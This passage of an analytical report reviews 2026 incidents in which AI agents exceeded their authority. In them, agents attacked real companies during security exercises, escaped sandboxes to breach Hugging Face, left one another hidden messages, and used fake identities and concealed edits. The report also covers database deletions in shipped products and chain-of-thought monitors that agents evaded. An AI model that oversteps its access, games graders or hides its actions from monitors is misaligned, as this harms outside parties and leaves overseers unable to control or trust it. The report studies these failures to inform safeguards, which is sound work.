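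The signals most likely to repair a fault are therefore those that someone can verify without relying on the user's approval, such as an agent retrying an action after a refusal, records being gone, or a held-out attack succeeding. Approval is safer as a guide to where to look for faults than as a training reward. A company that does train on approval, as Cursor does, needs at least one measure outside the reward, such as the editing rate that revealed Composer's needless questions.

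Alarms from a monitor carry a different risk, because training on them can teach a model to evade the monitor. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* describes OpenAI research in which training rewarded a model for cheating but punished it for writing about cheating in its reasoning. The model kept cheating, but learned to do so without leaving evidence that the monitor would catch. A company can reduce this risk by using alarms to find and fix faulty tasks and rewards, while keeping the monitor's verdicts on the model's reasoning out of the reward.

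That precaution may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet Astra's ability to control what appears there increased during training, and the company was still investigating why. If monitors get weaker without anyone intending it, fewer alarms after a repair could mean that the agent oversteps less or that the monitor misses more. To find out which, a company has to plant known violations each time the model changes and count how many the monitor catches.

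## Case reports: agents that exceeded their authority

A company can plant only the violations it has thought of. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had attacked real computer systems. These cases and a few accidents in ordinary products show which safeguards failed or were missing when agents exceeded their authority.

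### Anthropic's security exercises

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

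The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had left off the classifiers and monitoring it uses with released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look for the text. That left the network configuration as the main barrier, and nobody had checked that it was in place.

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked it in four separate runs. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
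- Claude Mythos 5, a model available to selected partners, published a malicious package on a public software registry. The registry's own security systems removed it in under an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after realising that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.
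- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. It had first tried to abandon the task because its target was no longer reachable, but the exercise gave it no way to do so.

The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and nobody noticed the attacks at the time. Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The next day it found three of the cases, the earliest from April. The Opus 4.6 case dated from January but was discovered only in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July hadn't noticed anything.

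In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic accepts that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence and generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, after the fact. It now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim turns out to be false, the agent has no rule to follow.

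### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that Claude had been told everything was simulated and so had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic revised this account, provisionally on 31 August and in full on 9 September. It still blamed the open connection, but it also found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

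The new evidence came from restarting models partway through the recorded runs and changing what they had found. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they received the same tool results without the rest of the run.

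Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as real but treated it as covered by the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorised, so a prompt naming the permitted targets would probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

The internal research model's decision to stop also became less reassuring when Anthropic reran the model from that point and found that it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. In July, Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately.

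Anthropic's preference for a more usable product may have contributed to the behaviour of Mythos 5. The company had trained two versions. One practised on deliberately impossible tasks, on which it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other skipped this training and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation, but Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable. Its everyday usefulness was little evidence of what it would do when it got stuck, and Anthropic now considers leaving out the training a mistake.

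### The UK institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, and this barrier held. AISI did not monitor the runs live or instruct the agents to leave outsiders alone.

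Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic had found no attempts at concealment in its own four incidents, so even a careful study of those runs would not have shown everything Mythos 5 might do.

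The behaviour began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concluded that harm had sometimes been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

Some prompts were faulty and led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This explains only part of the behaviour, because the agent also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough, so more capable agents kept the same access.

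### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke out of sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the public internet while they worked on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran these evaluations without the safety classifiers, system prompts and Auto-review that it uses in its products. Its monitoring of written reasoning did not cover the evaluations either.

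The agents found flaws in an internal software service, used it to reach the internet and left one another messages there. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for solutions to their exercises. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises discussed in the messages. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but wrongly expected the grader to require more.

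OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next alert to expose the problem came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began and nearly eight weeks after staff saw the first signs.

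A better detector would not have corrected the decision on 27 June. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

These agents bypassed technical controls, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. The long-running model that OpenAI paused came closer to disabling its own oversight when it started a second copy of its coding agent without permission checks.

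### Everyday tasks and shipped products

In September, Anthropic thought the behaviour in its four incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described much less severe cases, some involving US government websites. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

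*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that the cases included a false murder tip to Philadelphia police and a federal form that an agent had been told not to submit. A Korean forum summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says the cases described in detail arose during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. In most of them, Claude could not finish the task as instructed and worked around a limit instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of this, but notes that real users set ambiguous tasks every day. It turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that security and monitoring were adequate.

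Anthropic's tests in September had already suggested that the problem extended beyond security work. In simulated coding jobs that an agent could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Agents in shipped products have caused accidents with less persistence. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. The freeze evidently left the agent able to make them. The agent acknowledged what it had done when asked about it afterwards.

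In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request to the cloud provider, Railway, deleted both the database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The founder, Jeremy Crane, published an account the next day. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the error should have been confined to a test environment, but the access token also worked on live systems. Railway did not ask for confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the data. Crane blamed these arrangements more than the model.

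The owners of these databases noticed the damage quickly because they needed the data. In the evaluations, the damage affected strangers, so the people running the tests had no similar way to notice it.

### The causes compared

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents as one kind of failure will lead to the wrong remedies. Sorting the cases by what happened to the relevant guardrail supports that warning, although most cases have more than one cause.

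| Case | Main cause | Contributing cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Absent: sealed network, cyber classifiers, stated scope | Too late: staff found them months afterwards |
| AISI | Absent: internet limits, cyber classifiers, live monitoring | Too late: the alert came after three days |
| Hugging Face | Bypassed: the sandbox | Too late: the alert came eight days after the break-in |
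| Anthropic's October cases | Bypassed: access barriers, tool limits, an instruction | Absent: clear scope in some tasks |
| Replit | Bypassed: the freeze | Absent: a technical block on changing live data |
| PocketOS | Absent: confirmation before deletion, separate backups | Blind: the token worked on test and live systems alike |

The alert of 27 June doesn't fit any of these causes, because the safeguard worked in time but people let the run continue.

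Guardrails probably fail to recognise actions more often than the table suggests, because these failures leave no record. Anthropic found an example when it replayed the incidents through a monitor designed to review internal agents' work afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

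But removing the reasoning can also cause a monitor to miss harm. In the internal research model's run, the monitor raised a flag only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Since the reasoning hid one incident and revealed another, a company has good reason to run the monitor both with and without it.

### How many would a product guardrail have stopped?

Anthropic tested its product safeguards on the first three incidents. The cyber classifiers would have blocked all of them, usually before the agent acted, because the instructions described an attack. When the classifiers judged only the actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns. These results are good evidence that a customer could not easily have used Claude in this way, but they are much less informative about whether the classifiers can tell an authorised attack from an unauthorised one, which a security team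 would need. The classifiers also aren't designed to catch an unwanted form submission or the deletion of a database.

Auto mode is a more relevant test because its classifier judges whether the user authorised an action. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, and Anthropic believes this would have stopped both attacks. In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Auto mode would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions. That run looked like a normal exercise, which auto mode's rules allow.

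OpenAI's results are also encouraging but preliminary. A model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with OpenAI's production software and system prompt. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI had improved this monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so the result may overstate how well the monitors would catch a new kind of attack.

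Product guardrails would probably have stopped all six serious evaluation incidents (Anthropic's four, AISI's and OpenAI's) if a cyber classifier counts as a guardrail. I include the Opus 4.6 and AISI cases because they involved the same kind of exercise. If the guardrail has to judge whether the agent was authorised, the replays support this conclusion for only three incidents: Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Hugging Face.

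The guardrails in place did not stop either of the two product accidents. In both, credentials without permission to delete live data would have prevented the deletion regardless of what the agent had concluded, unless it found another way to delete the data.

These counts don't measure how often guardrails succeed. The evaluation incidents happened with product guardrails off, so the guardrails look effective when those incidents are replayed with them on. The product accidents made the news because the guardrails had failed, while deletions that a guardrail prevented rarely get reported.

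### What the cases leave uncertain

The share of runs that go wrong varies greatly with the conditions. Anthropic's July review, which covered many models and exercises, found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had a very hard task and open internet access, and it overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary work.

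Surveys don't fill the gap. Cross cites a report by Salt Security, a security vendor, in which nearly half of the professionals surveyed had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. That figure combines confirmed and suspected actions, and it doesn't show how many tasks those agents completed without trouble.

Organisations also choose what to publish. Anthropic withheld names and details from its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything about its incident. The public accounts of the product accidents come largely from the customers affected. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, so other companies that have reported nothing may simply not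 have looked.

Early explanations can also be wrong in ways that affect the remedy. Anthropic gave a mainly operational explanation in July and took about a month to include the models' reasoning. A company that acted only on the July explanation would have sealed its test network, which was necessary, but would have had little reason to check whether a model's mistaken account of its situation could also mislead the monitor.
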